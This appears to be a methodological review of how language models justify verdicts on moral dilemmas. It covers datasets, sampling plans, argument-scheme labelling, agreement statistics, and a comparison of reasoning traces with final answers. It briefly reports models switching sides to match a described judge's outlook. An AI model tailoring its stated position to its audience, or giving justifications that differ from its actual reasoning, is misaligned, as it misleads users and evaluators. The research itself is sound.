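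In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, 13 models answered six classic dilemmas, and a judge model placed each answer on Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development. The choice of dilemma had almost no effect on the average stage, which ranged from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking the models to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference either.

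The two results are compatible because the labels measure different things. A stage label largely reflects how abstract and principled an explanation sounds, and 86 per cent of the answers were already in the top two stages. A rationale depends much more on the facts of the case. Argument schemes probably fall in between, because an argument from expert opinion requires an expert, but value-based practical reasoning fits almost any dilemma.

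### Ambiguous dilemmas and clear ones

Many studies take their dilemmas from MoralChoice, which Scherrer, Shi and colleagues built to survey 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). It has 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill". In one clear scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run them over. An ambiguous one involves a terminally ill mother in constant pain who asks her child to help her die.

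Scherrer and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft the clear scenarios, and three annotators judged whether each had an obviously better action. The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand, ten for each rule. They then used an older OpenAI model to produce more and removed duplicates and incoherent cases.

Henselmans and colleagues sampled 200 of the ambiguous scenarios and no clear ones, because verdicts in clear cases are trivial to justify. That is sensible for testing how well a model can defend its position. A survey of argument types can also include a few clear cases as a control, because when every model gives the same verdict, differences in their arguments can't come from disagreement about the verdict.

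A model may consistently choose one side of a dilemma that its writers find ambiguous. On the ambiguous half of MoralChoice, several of the 2023 models split their choices about 80 to 20 on average, and in a dilemma about helping a mother die, four models from three companies all strongly preferred refusing. If a model always reaches the same verdict, a researcher sees only its arguments for that side. It helps to ask each question a few times in a pilot and keep some dilemmas on which the models disagree.

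A model may also avoid the choice by finding a compromise. The solver check in *Consistency Is Not Validity* excludes dilemmas in which somebody could fulfil both duties. The nurse's dilemma would fail this check, because the nurse could persuade the colleague to report the error, which would protect patients without betraying a confidence. To rule out this compromise, the prompt can add that the colleague has refused and that the nurse must decide before the shift ends.

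Short vignettes also make it easy to see which facts matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked members of the public to compare answers from six models with answers from ordinary people. On 12 published vignettes, four models did significantly better than people at identifying the morally relevant features. On 12 new vignettes, which mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, no model did better and three did significantly worse.

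The models in that study are old, and some of the published vignettes may have been in their training data, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current models. But the problem remains for a survey of arguments. If "hospital policy requires a report" is one of only four sentences in a dilemma, almost any model will mention the policy. Adding details about the shift and the ward better tests whether the model would pick out the policy.

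### Forced choices and open answers

MoralLens required each model to answer A or B. This format makes verdicts easy to count and gives every model the same options, but it can produce arguments that the model would not otherwise make. One response about two criminals and two women stated that there was no justifiable reason to prefer either pair, then chose the first pair listed. Samway and colleagues repeated a question up to ten times until they got a valid answer. Most failures were formatting errors, but the procedure also discards any principled refusal to rank the two groups.

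The effect of a forced choice is hard to correct for, because studies disagree about its direction. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews this work. One study found that models' survey answers move towards random choice after researchers correct for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural effects grow stronger without fixed options, and a third found that answers are fairly consistent across formats.

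Some researchers use both formats. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which studies political bias, uses a five-point agreement scale to compare conditions, and also uses open text because it is closer to how people normally use assistants. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares short answers with long ones and codes both with the same list of 301 values, so that the coding scheme can't cause a difference between them.

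Open answers are the better default for classifying arguments, since the researcher wants to study the text. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) points out that open questions also bring out opinions the researcher did not think to list. Henselmans and colleagues removed MoralChoice's two suggested actions for a similar reason and accepted any verdict, including conditional ones such as "report it unless the colleague does so first". A researcher who needs countable verdicts can ask the model to choose A or B in a second message, after it has given its argument.

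### Free and assigned positions

Letting a model choose its position shows which arguments it prefers, while assigning it a position shows which ones it can make. Suppose a model always says the nurse should report the error, and always argues from consequences. If told to defend silence, it might argue well that a harmless first mistake is an exceptional case. This would show that the model can use that scheme, and that it didn't do so when choosing freely because of a preference or the verdict it chose.

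Assigning positions also makes comparisons between models fairer. Reporting the error is easy to defend with a rule, while silence is easier to defend by describing the colleague's distress. Two models that reach different verdicts may therefore use different argument schemes only because they are defending different sides. Assigning both models the same side removes this cause, but we can then no longer see which side or argument each would have chosen.

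Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, put 300 contested questions, 200 of them from MoralChoice, to four models. Each model answered every question five times, and its most frequent answer counted as its belief. The researchers then paraphrased the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145. The models debated these in pairs, and a weaker model judged the debates. The researchers had the models defend both their own side and the opposite one to compare the two conditions.

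All four models won more often when they defended their own beliefs. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those *against* the model's belief as clearer and more relevant.

The judge may partly explain the first result. It chose the same side of a question in about 85 per cent of debates, whichever model argued for that side. If the judge shared the debaters' moral views, as models often do, the debaters would have won more often when arguing for their own side, even if their arguments were no better. Every model also held a steady view on all 145 questions, so the results may not apply to dilemmas that leave a model undecided.

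Carro and colleagues did not classify the arguments by scheme, but in GPT-5's assessment, the models cited more evidence and gave more examples when arguing against their beliefs. Arguments from example and from expert opinion may therefore be more common when models defend assigned positions. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to label the arguments in the existing debates and check.

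They also found that a "free" choice of position depends on the audience. When the prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. Without a description of the judge, it rarely argued against its own belief. A prompt meant to elicit a model's own position should therefore not describe the audience.

An earlier design combines chosen and assigned positions in one conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, let a model choose an action in each of 472 Chinese-language scenarios, then assigned the other action to an opposing model for a two-round debate. They used the debates to test how firmly models held their choices. The transcripts could also provide arguments for both a chosen and an assigned position on every scenario, although the two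 come from different models.

### Repeated samples

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one answer may not be typical. Scherrer and colleagues put each ambiguous scenario to a model in six forms (three wordings, each with the two actions in either order) and took ten answers to each form, for 60 answers per scenario. Kilov and colleagues began with five answers per vignette but used only the first, because the five were largely similar. But answers with similar meanings can still use different schemes, so it is better to compare their scheme labels before dropping the extra samples.

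Repeated answers to one dilemma are not a substitute for more dilemmas. If n answers come in groups of m per dilemma, and answers to the same dilemma have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent answers:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between answers to the same dilemma (ρ) is 0.5, ten answers to each of 20 dilemmas give as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36, independent answers. One answer to each of 200 dilemmas would give as much as 200. A researcher who wants to estimate how often a model uses each scheme should therefore spend most of the budget on new dilemmas, but testing whether changing one fact alters the argument requires many answers to the same dilemma.

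### One language or several

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish on four sets of moral questions. Three of the sets were translated. For the fourth, people had given their judgements separately in each language, and the models' F1 score against those judgements was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation errors can't explain this gap, since the questions in the fourth set weren't translated.

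The moral theories in the models' explanations varied less. Utilitarianism was the most common in five of the six languages, with a share between 0.38 and 0.56. In Hindi, deontology was the most common, at 0.38. Social contract theory stayed between 0.10 and 0.14 in all six languages, and divine command theory never exceeded 0.03.

This suggests that a study in one language would give a fair idea of the theories a model invokes but a poor idea of its verdicts. The evidence about theories is weaker. The verdicts came from all 13 models, but the theory shares came only from Qwen-3.5-27B, and another model assigned the labels. An expert checked 40 of the explanations, half in English and half in Hindi. The average error in the theory scores was 0.07 for English and 0.14 for Hindi, so some of the Hindi exception could come from labelling errors. A theory is also a much broader category than a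 scheme, and schemes may vary more between languages.

More recent models also change their verdicts with the language of the prompt. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, 18 choices between two values in Korean and in English. Each model preferred a different value in Korean than in English on two to six of the 18 choices.

### A sampling plan for the nurse's dilemma

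The plan below tests whether a model's scheme changes when the facts do. The base version is the original case plus the two facts that rule out a compromise (the colleague's refusal and the end-of-shift deadline). It mentions no policy, expert or earlier case. It leaves out the colleague's age and gender because such details changed the arguments in MoralLens.

Each variant adds one sentence to the base version. Every type of change has a sentence that favours reporting and one that favours silence.

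| Change | Favours reporting | Favours silence | Scheme to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | The same mistake could kill the next patient. | A report would end the colleague's career. | Consequences |
| A rule | Policy requires a report of every dosing error. | Policy exempts errors that cause no harm. | Established rule |
| An expert | The head of patient safety advises reporting harmless errors. | The head of patient safety advises handling harmless errors informally. | Expert opinion |
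| An unequal burden | The ward reported a new nurse for the same mistake. | The ward spared a senior nurse who made the same mistake. | Analogy or established rule, with fairness as the value |

Three more versions are needed. One adds an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that the ward was repainted in spring, because any extra sentence might change the answer a little. Another contains all four sentences for reporting, and the third contains all four for silence. In the versions with a single added fact, a model may cite the policy simply because it is the only new fact. When all four facts are present, the argument the model puts first is better evidence of which one it prefers.

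This makes 12 versions. A model answers three wordings of the question ten times each, which gives 30 open answers per version and 360 in total. It also gives 60 answers on the base version with an assigned position, 30 for each side. Labellers should code each argument in an answer separately, because labelling the whole answer as value-based practical reasoning could hide changes in the arguments.

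If the share of answers with an argument from established rule rises from 10 to 40 per cent when the policy appears, the difference is nearly three standard errors, assuming the answers are independent. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent is only about one standard error, which is too small to detect reliably with 30 answers.

The paired sentences help explain any change. A model that discusses the policy whichever side the policy favours is responding to the facts. If it cites the policy only when the policy supports reporting, and recommends reporting in every version, it is probably picking facts to fit a settled verdict. If it argues from consequences in all 12 versions, even when the only new fact is a rule or an expert's advice, that is good evidence of a fixed habit, at least for this dilemma.

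To find out whether the habit is general, a researcher can write the same 12 versions for 20 dilemmas from different areas of life. One answer to each wording is then enough, for a total of 720 answers per model and 60 for each type of version. Adding a second language doubles the number, so it makes sense to begin with only the base version and the two combined ones. It also makes sense to have a native speaker check that words such as "policy" and "report" have the same force in both languages.

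## Labelling the arguments and checking the labels

The sampling plan for the nurse's dilemma produces 360 open answers per model. To count the argument types in them, labellers split each answer into arguments, supply any unstated premises or conclusions, assign a scheme to each argument, and compare their labels with another person's. Most published guidance covers how to choose a scheme, but the two steps before that choice often determine the label.

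### Splitting an answer into arguments

Here, an argument is one conclusion plus the premises that jointly support it. Labellers can test whether two premises belong to the same argument by deleting one and checking whether the other becomes weaker. "Policy requires a report for every dosing error" gives the nurse a reason to report only if this was a dosing error, so those two premises form one argument. If the answer also says that patients need honest staff, deleting that sentence doesn't weaken the appeal to policy, so honesty and policy are separate arguments.

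Some sentences support a premise instead of the verdict. "Policy requires a report because unreported errors tend to happen again" contains an argument from consequences for the policy and an argument from established rule for reporting the error. Labellers should keep both and note what each one supports. Otherwise the labels won't distinguish a model that defends rules by their results from one that argues directly from results.

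Repeating a claim does not add a new argument. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) labels the arguments that other annotators had already marked in a transcript of the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. It also quotes a passage from when Trump was still a prospective candidate, in which a claim about illegal immigration is supported mostly by repetition. Models do something similar when they restate their verdict in a closing paragraph.

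Words such as "so" are unreliable signs of an argument. The earlier annotators had marked an inference where Trump joked that he was opening a business on Pennsylvania Avenue, "so" he would get to that street one way or another. People also differ in how many arguments they see. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe an exercise with Swedish newspaper editorials in which one annotator found twice as many argument schemes as another.

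### One label per answer or one per argument

A researcher can avoid these difficulties by giving each answer a single label. Henselmans and colleagues had a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each text and pick its most prominent scheme. This suited their purpose because they then put that scheme's critical questions to the model. But "most prominent" could mean the first argument, the longest or the most important. Two labellers who understand the phrase differently can disagree even when they read the text the same way.

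Giving each answer a single label also discards any other arguments it contains. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) uses 21 speeches from broadcast debates, which contain 60 labelled arguments. One label per speech would have discarded 39 of them. Suppose one model always gives only an argument from consequences, while another gives the same argument and then adds the hospital's policy and the new nurse's case. With one label per answer, both could be recorded as arguing from consequences 100 per cent of the time.

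Counting every argument, on the other hand, lets long answers dominate the total. If a model writes six arguments about one dilemma and one about each of five others, more than half of the labels come from the first dilemma. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each argument's weight by the number of arguments in its answer, so that every answer counts equally. They can also report the share of answers that contain each scheme, which is easy to understand, though the shares will add up to more than 100 per cent.

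Researchers who label each argument and mark the main one can always work out the single-label result later, while keeping a record of the arguments that a single label would leave out.

### Supplying what is unstated

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues built *EthiX* from 22 Kialo debates. From each debate they took the arguments attached directly to the main thesis and the replies to them. They included the next level of replies if users had given them an impact score above zero, or if the score was zero but the annotator thought the point original. In 52 per cent of cases the text was a single statement without a stated conclusion, so they had to complete the argument.

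They took the missing part from the thesis or from the argument being answered, then chose a scheme for the completed argument. The dataset contains the original wording so that the additions don't influence its users.

A model's answer usually states its verdict, which makes its argument easier to label. Labellers should still record anything they add to the argument in a separate column, so that another labeller can see whether a disagreement is about the labelling scheme or the addition.

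Filling in the scheme's template with the argument's content is a good way to check the label. Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave annotators arguments that already had scheme labels and asked them to fill in the blanks, such as the event and its effect in an argument from cause to effect. The annotators' agreement on what to write was 0.88. They discarded nine of the 60 arguments because neither annotator could see how the argument fitted the scheme earlier annotators had given it.

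In the nurse's case, suppose a labeller calls "patients need to be able to trust staff" an argument from consequences. The template requires the labeller to name a good result of reporting, so they would have to write something like "patients will trust the staff more". The model never claimed this, so the label is doubtful.

### One sentence through the Argument Scheme Key

Visser and colleagues proposed the Argument Scheme Key, a numbered series of two-way choices that leads to a scheme, to help labellers choose among Walton's 60 main schemes. Lawrence, Visser and Reed (2019) built the key into a program for annotating arguments, described in *An Online Annotation Assistant for Argument Schemes*.

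To label the sentence "Reporting gives the ward a chance to fix the cause before somebody is hurt", the labeller first adds the conclusion, "so the nurse should report the error". Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues followed the questions below for a similar argument about abortion.

| Question in the key | Answer for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Does the argument rely on a source's opinion or character? | No |
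| Is the conclusion about a course of action? | Yes, reporting the error |
| Does the argument focus on the outcome of the action? | Yes, the ward can fix the cause |
| Does the conclusion promote a positive outcome? | Yes |
| Does the course of action assist someone else? | No |
| Does the course of action promote a goal? | Yes, preventing the next error |

The resulting label is argument from positive consequences. The fifth answer is "no", even though reporting obviously helps future patients, because Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also answered "no" for the claim that legal abortion improves the health of pregnant people. A labeller who wants results comparable to theirs should answer "yes" only for help to a particular person in need.

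The added conclusion changes the label. Without it, the sentence recommends nothing, so the answer to the second question is "no". The labeller then has to decide whether the argument explicitly mentions values, which it doesn't, and later whether it relies on a causal relation, which it does. Because the relation is familiar, the labeller classifies the sentence as an argument from cause to effect.

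Adding the verdict to an argument can rule out the label "argument from values". *Multi-Class versus Means-End* (Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein, 2025) cuts the key down to the three questions needed to separate four schemes. In this version, a labeller can reach argument from values only if the conclusion is *not* about a course of action. "Patients need honest staff" can therefore be an argument from values on its own, but not with "so the nurse should report it" added.

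The key also has no entry for value-based practical reasoning, which Walton treats as a subtype of practical reasoning. Visser and colleagues noticed the gap when their two annotators disagreed about Clinton's argument that the wealthy should be taxed because it was time they paid their fair share. One labelled it practical reasoning and the other an argument from values.

A study of moral answers therefore needs its own version of the key. The simplest rule is to add the verdict every time and include two more questions on the branch for courses of action. One is whether the argument names a value but no goal or outcome (argument from values), and the other is whether it ties a goal to a value (value-based practical reasoning).

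### Three common confusions

*Cause to effect and consequences.* *EthiX* applies the label "cause to effect" to an argument that palliative care is very expensive, so people who choose euthanasia are more likely to be poor. In a debate about legalising euthanasia, many readers would take this as an objection and add "so we should not legalise it", which makes it an argument from negative consequences. Consequences is the better label when the speaker uses the effect as a reason for or against doing something. Speakers defending a verdict will usually do this, so cause to effect should be fairly rare in their arguments.

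*Expert opinion and the argument the expert gives.* The label is expert opinion when only the expert's word supports the claim. "We should wear masks because the World Health Organization says so" gets this label, even though it also suggests that masks do some good. If a model cites the head of patient safety and also explains how reporting prevents errors, the explanation is a second argument.

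*Example and analogy.* Another participant in the abortion debate called the war on drugs a good example of why prohibition doesn't work. This could be an example supporting a general claim about prohibition, or an analogy between drugs and abortion. A single step in the key separates the two by whether the argument relies on a general claim. "The ward reported a new nurse for the same mistake" is an analogy because it goes straight from one case to another. "Last month's report led to clearer syringe labels, which shows that reporting works" is an example because it uses one case to support a general claim.

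### How often people agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of arguments that both label the same way, and p_e is the share expected if each assigned labels at random but in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

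Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence (2025) provide a third set of human labels, QT-Schemes, in *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue*. It comes from five episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which an audience questions politicians and other guests.

| Labelled arguments | Schemes available | Share labelled twice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton–Trump debate | 60 | 10.2% | 0.723 |
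| *EthiX* | 60, later cut to 8 | about 13% | 0.523 |
| QT-Schemes | 24 | 12% | 0.39 |

The highest figure rests on about 50 arguments, so sampling error alone could move it by roughly 0.13 in either direction. Visser and colleagues obtained it with an earlier decision tree and later proposed the key as an improvement. *EthiX* gives better evidence of how well the key works, though its second labeller was a doctoral student in explainable AI who had practised on only ten arguments. That student labelled three debates, two of them about Covid-19.

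Training helps labellers agree. In a study by Elena Musi and colleagues, cited by Visser and colleagues, agreement among non-experts using a different set of schemes rose from 0.1 to 0.307 after more training and better guidelines. But the two people who labelled *Question Time* were specialists, and they had the lowest kappa of the three. They gave a scheme to only 441 of the 891 arguments they examined. A labelling guide needs an option for arguments that fit no scheme, because forcing labellers to choose one would fill the rarer categories with guesses.

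Raw percentages can hide poor agreement when one label dominates. In a separate exercise with Wagemans' periodic table, the Clinton–Trump annotators agreed on whether an argument relied on a source in 98 per cent of cases, but kappa was only 0.658. Almost no arguments relied on one, so the annotators were likely to agree by chance. The figures are consistent with one disagreement in a sample of 50 arguments.

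Value-based practical reasoning could have the same effect in a study of models. Suppose two labellers each assign this scheme to 70 per cent of the arguments and divide the rest evenly among three other schemes. If they agree on 80 per cent of the arguments, kappa is only 0.58. It is therefore worth reporting agreement for each common scheme as well as for the whole set.

Breaking the task into smaller questions makes each one easier to answer, but creates more chances for error. Wagemans' system uses three questions. Kappa was 0.851 for whether an argument compares two things or concerns only one, and 0.778 for whether a statement is one of fact, value or policy. Kappa fell to 0.689 when the answers were combined. Because a single unclear answer was enough to prevent an argument from being given a type, 17 per cent of the arguments had none, compared with only 3 per cent under Walton's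 schemes.

### How accurate automatic labelling is

Few researchers can afford to have people label thousands of arguments, so a language model usually does most of the labelling. Three studies from 2025 show how well older models did this.

*Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) reports the largest comparison, in which seven language models labelled the *EthiX* arguments, with positive and negative consequences merged into one type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, using a prompt with two examples and a short ChatGPT-written description of each type. Heinrich and colleagues compared choosing a type from a list with going through the questions in their shortened key. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues tested models on *Question Time*.

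All three report macro F1. An F1 score combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that the labeller finds). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the types, so rare types count as much as common ones. The table includes BERT and RoBERTa, which are small language models that researchers train on labelled examples.

| Labeller | Arguments | Types | Macro F1 |
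|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *EthiX* | 7 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *EthiX*, four schemes | 4 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Machine-generated, same four schemes | 4 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, from a list | *EthiX*, another four schemes | 4 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, through the key | Same | 4 | 0.44 |
| Trained BERT, from a list | Same | 4 | 0.72 |
| Trained BERT, through the key | Same | 4 | 0.68 |
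| Llama 3.3 70B | *Question Time* | 24 | 0.29 |
| Trained RoBERTa | *Question Time* | 8 groups of schemes | 0.62 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the *EthiX* labels 65 per cent of the time, with one class fewer to choose from than the human labellers had. If the dataset's kappa covers the eight final classes, the two human labellers gave the same label to about 59 per cent of the arguments. The model was therefore about as close to the dataset's labels as the second person was. Current models are probably better, but we can't measure how much better using labels that people dispute this often.

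Merging types raises the score, as the *Question Time* results show, partly because it removes some of the hardest choices. For example, analogy and example belong to the same group there. Merging is reasonable for a study that only counts broad types, but less useful for one in which the arguments are also questioned, because analogy and example have different critical questions.

### Why the perfect score does not transfer

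The gap between 0.72 and 1.00 comes from the arguments, not the number of types, since both tests used the same four. Earlier researchers had told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which scheme to use and had them write out its premises and conclusion. One argument from expert opinion begins by stating that Nora Volkow is an expert in neuroscience and drug abuse research, so a labeller hardly needs to understand the argument to classify it.

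In a study of moral reasoning, a model also generates the answers, but nobody tells it which scheme to follow. It omits premises, puts several arguments in one paragraph, and rarely names the scheme it is using.

Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues tested the transfer from generated arguments to real debate. When they trained RoBERTa only on complete generated arguments, its macro F1 on the individual schemes in *Question Time* was 0.01. Deleting parts of the training arguments, to imitate how people leave things unsaid, raised it to 0.03, and further training on real debates raised it to 0.09. Models' answers are probably more explicit than live debate or posts on Kialo, so a good labeller's accuracy on them may well lie between 0.65 and 1.00, though only a test on such answers can settle it.

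Trained classifiers also do worse on new topics. In the original *EthiX* experiments, the best of six small models scored 0.63 when its training data included arguments from every debate. When Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues left the tested debate out of training, the best average was 0.52. The nurse's dilemma would be a new topic for a classifier trained on Kialo.

### Why the key did not help language models

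People seem to label arguments more consistently with a decision tree, but GPT-4o-mini did much worse with one. Most of the decline came from the question of whether the conclusion is about a course of action. The model answered this question correctly for three of the ten arguments from consequences that Heinrich and colleagues tested, but it recognised all ten when it chose from a list.

Missing conclusions are a likely reason. Of the 174 arguments from consequences in *EthiX*, 109 leave something unstated, according to Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues. Someone who sees only "access to legal abortion improves the health and safety of pregnant people" could fairly answer that it isn't about a course of action. The human labellers had added the conclusion before they used the key. The same three researchers tried putting the key's steps into their prompts and saw no meaningful improvement,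 but they didn't instruct the models to complete the arguments first. Doing so would take little work and would test the key more fairly.

Asking a model to explain its label is a weak substitute for checking the label. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues found that some explanations of correct labels quoted the wrong part of the argument, and others fitted the scheme but were too general to refer to the argument.

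Henselmans and colleagues (2026) used a much newer labeller, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is probably more accurate than any in the table. But it was the only model that assigned schemes, as a second judge, GPT-5.4, scored only the quality of the defences. The large share of value-based practical reasoning in their results therefore depends on one model's labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the nine models tested, so some of the texts it labelled were its own.

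### Correcting the counts for labelling errors

Labelling errors skew the counts. When GPT-4o-mini chose from a list, it found all ten arguments from consequences in a test of 40, but its precision of 0.59 implies that it gave the same label to seven others. Counting its labels would therefore put the share of arguments from consequences at 42.5 per cent, when the true share was 25 per cent.

If a researcher knows how often a labeller makes each kind of mistake, the true share can be estimated. Let s be the share of true cases that the labeller finds, f the share of other arguments that it wrongly flags, and p the true share of the scheme. The share that the labeller reports is then

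observed = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (observed − f) / (s − f)

In an example with invented rates, a labeller finds 80 per cent of the true arguments from consequences and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If it flags 16 per cent of a model's arguments, the corrected estimate of the true share is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 8.6 per cent, roughly half the flagged share.

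If the labeller flags 8 per cent of another model's arguments as appeals to consequences, the formula gives −2.9 per cent, which is impossible for a share. With these rates, the labeller would flag about 10 per cent of arguments even if none appealed to consequences, so the result can't be distinguished from zero.

The estimate is also imprecise. If the 16 per cent came from 200 arguments, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent range of about 1 to 16 per cent for the true share. For a rare scheme, the estimate depends most on the false alarm rate, f. If f were 7 per cent instead of 10, the estimate would rise to 12.3 per cent, and if f were 13 per cent, it would fall to 4.5 per cent.

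The labeller's error rates may also differ between the models under test. Suppose two models both appeal to consequences in 20 per cent of their arguments, but the second phrases its other arguments in a way that raises the false alarm rate from 10 to 20 per cent. The labeller would report 24 per cent for the first model and 32 per cent for the second, a difference that comes entirely from labelling errors.

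To correct the counts for all the schemes together, a researcher needs a table of how often arguments of each scheme receive each label. With thirteen schemes, the table would need 169 rates, many of them estimated from a handful of arguments. Correcting the counts for the few common schemes and combining the rest is more practical.

### Checklist

- **Written guide.** Fix the rules for splitting answers, adding conclusions and ordering the questions before the main labelling begins. Try them out together with the list of schemes.
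- **Human-labelled sample.** Take it from the models under test, because rates measured on Kialo or television debates may not apply. With 300 arguments and a scheme that makes up a tenth of them, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for a false alarm rate of 10 per cent and 7 points for a recall of 80 per cent. Include arguments from every model, and more of them if the rates seem to differ.
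- **Independent human labels.** Have two people label the whole sample separately before they discuss it. Keep both sets of original labels as well as the agreed ones.
- **Hidden model names.** Remove them from the texts, so that a labeller's expectations about a company's models don't affect the labels.
- **Repeat labelling.** Run the automatic labeller at least twice on the same texts, with the schemes listed in a different order each time. A label that changes with the order is no better than a guess.
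- **Labellers from several model families.** Use at least one from a company whose models are not under test. Compare each labeller with the human sample as well as with the others, because models can agree on the same mistake.
- **Both sets of shares.** Publish the uncorrected figures beside the corrected ones, with the error rates used. If the ranking of the models changes when f moves by a few points, say so next to the ranking.

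## Comparing the reasoning before a verdict with the justification after it

A model may weigh several values in its reasoning but mention only a likely consequence to the user, so its reasoning and its answer can be classified under different argument schemes. If this happens often, a survey of visible answers gives a skewed picture of how models argue. Henselmans and colleagues looked for such differences using argument schemes, and Samway and colleagues did so using their list of moral rationales. Both found more appeals to consequences after the verdict than before it, but neither study establishes why.

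### Two texts from each model

Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. Seven of the models have a separate reasoning channel, and the researchers counted whatever the provider returned from that channel as the reasoning. They had the other two, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, reason in their visible output and mark where their answer began. All seven reasoning models ran at low reasoning effort, so the results may not hold for longer reasoning.

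Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labeled each text with a single scheme. OpenAI returned GPT-5.4's reasoning in encrypted form, so the comparison covered the other eight models and 1,600 pairs of texts.

| Model | Text used as the reasoning | Pairs with the same scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Provider's summary | 79.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Reasoning channel | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reasoning channel | 78.5% |
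| GLM 5.1 | Reasoning channel | 78.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Reasoning channel | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large | Visible chain of thought | 66.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Provider's summary | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | Visible chain of thought | 58.0% |

Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme in both texts, with about 72 per cent of labels in the reasoning and 67 per cent in the justification. Argument from consequences rose from about 8 to 16 per cent. Argument from established rule fell by 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

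These net changes understate how many pairs switched schemes, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The published percentages imply that about 180 justifications switched to an argument from consequences, while about 50 switched away from one. About 220 switched away from value-based practical reasoning, and about 140 switched to it.

### How much of the mismatch could be noise

The reasoning and the justification can get different labels because the model changed its argument or because the labeller read similar arguments differently. Human reviewers settled disagreements about the quality of the models' defences, but the paper reports no human check of the scheme labels.

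The labels matched in 72.4 per cent of pairs on average. Labels handed out at random in the same proportions would match about half the time, mostly because value-based practical reasoning would come up twice in 0.72 × 0.67 = 48 per cent of pairs. Cohen's kappa is therefore

κ = (0.724 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.45

The two people who labelled *EthiX* reached an agreement score of 0.523 when both read the same arguments. The comparison is rough because the lists and texts differ, but it suggests that ordinary disagreement about labels could account for much of the mismatch.

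Labelling errors alone could produce the observed agreement of 72 per cent. If every model used the same scheme in both texts, and the labeller identified it correctly 85 per cent of the time, both labels would be right in 0.85² = 72 per cent of pairs. This assumes that the errors are independent and scattered across many schemes. Real errors would be less independent, because a labeller that misreads the reasoning may misread the justification in the same way, so it would take a less accurate labeller to produce the same mismatch. Nobody has measured how accurate the labeller, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is on these texts.

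A parsing problem affects Llama's agreement figure, the lowest in the table. Llama often failed to mark where its answer began, and the program then treated the whole first reply as reasoning. Without Llama, average agreement is 74.5 per cent.

Labelling noise is a weaker explanation for the rise in arguments from consequences. Roughly 180 pairs switched to consequences, and roughly 50 switched away. These numbers would be about equal if both texts contained the same schemes and the labeller made the same kinds of error on each.

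The rise could still come from the labeller making errors at different rates on the two kinds of text. Suppose 5 per cent of each kind argue from consequences and the labeller finds 80 per cent of these. If its false alarm rate is 4 per cent on the reasoning and 13 per cent on the justifications, it would label about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications as arguing from consequences. The labeller might well raise more false alarms on a short answer that opens with a prediction than on a long discussion.

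People could check this by labelling a sample of both texts without knowing which was which.

### Which scheme is the most stable

Henselmans and colleagues call value-based practical reasoning by far the most stable scheme. When the reasoning had this label, the justification kept it 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for all the other schemes combined. But two-thirds of justifications get this label anyway, so high retention is to be expected even if the two texts are unrelated. A correction modelled on kappa takes this into account:

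corrected retention = (retention − share of justifications) / (1 − share of justifications)

| Scheme | Retention | Share of justifications | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based practical reasoning | 80.9% | 67% | 0.42 |
| Consequences | 60.6% | 16% | 0.53 |

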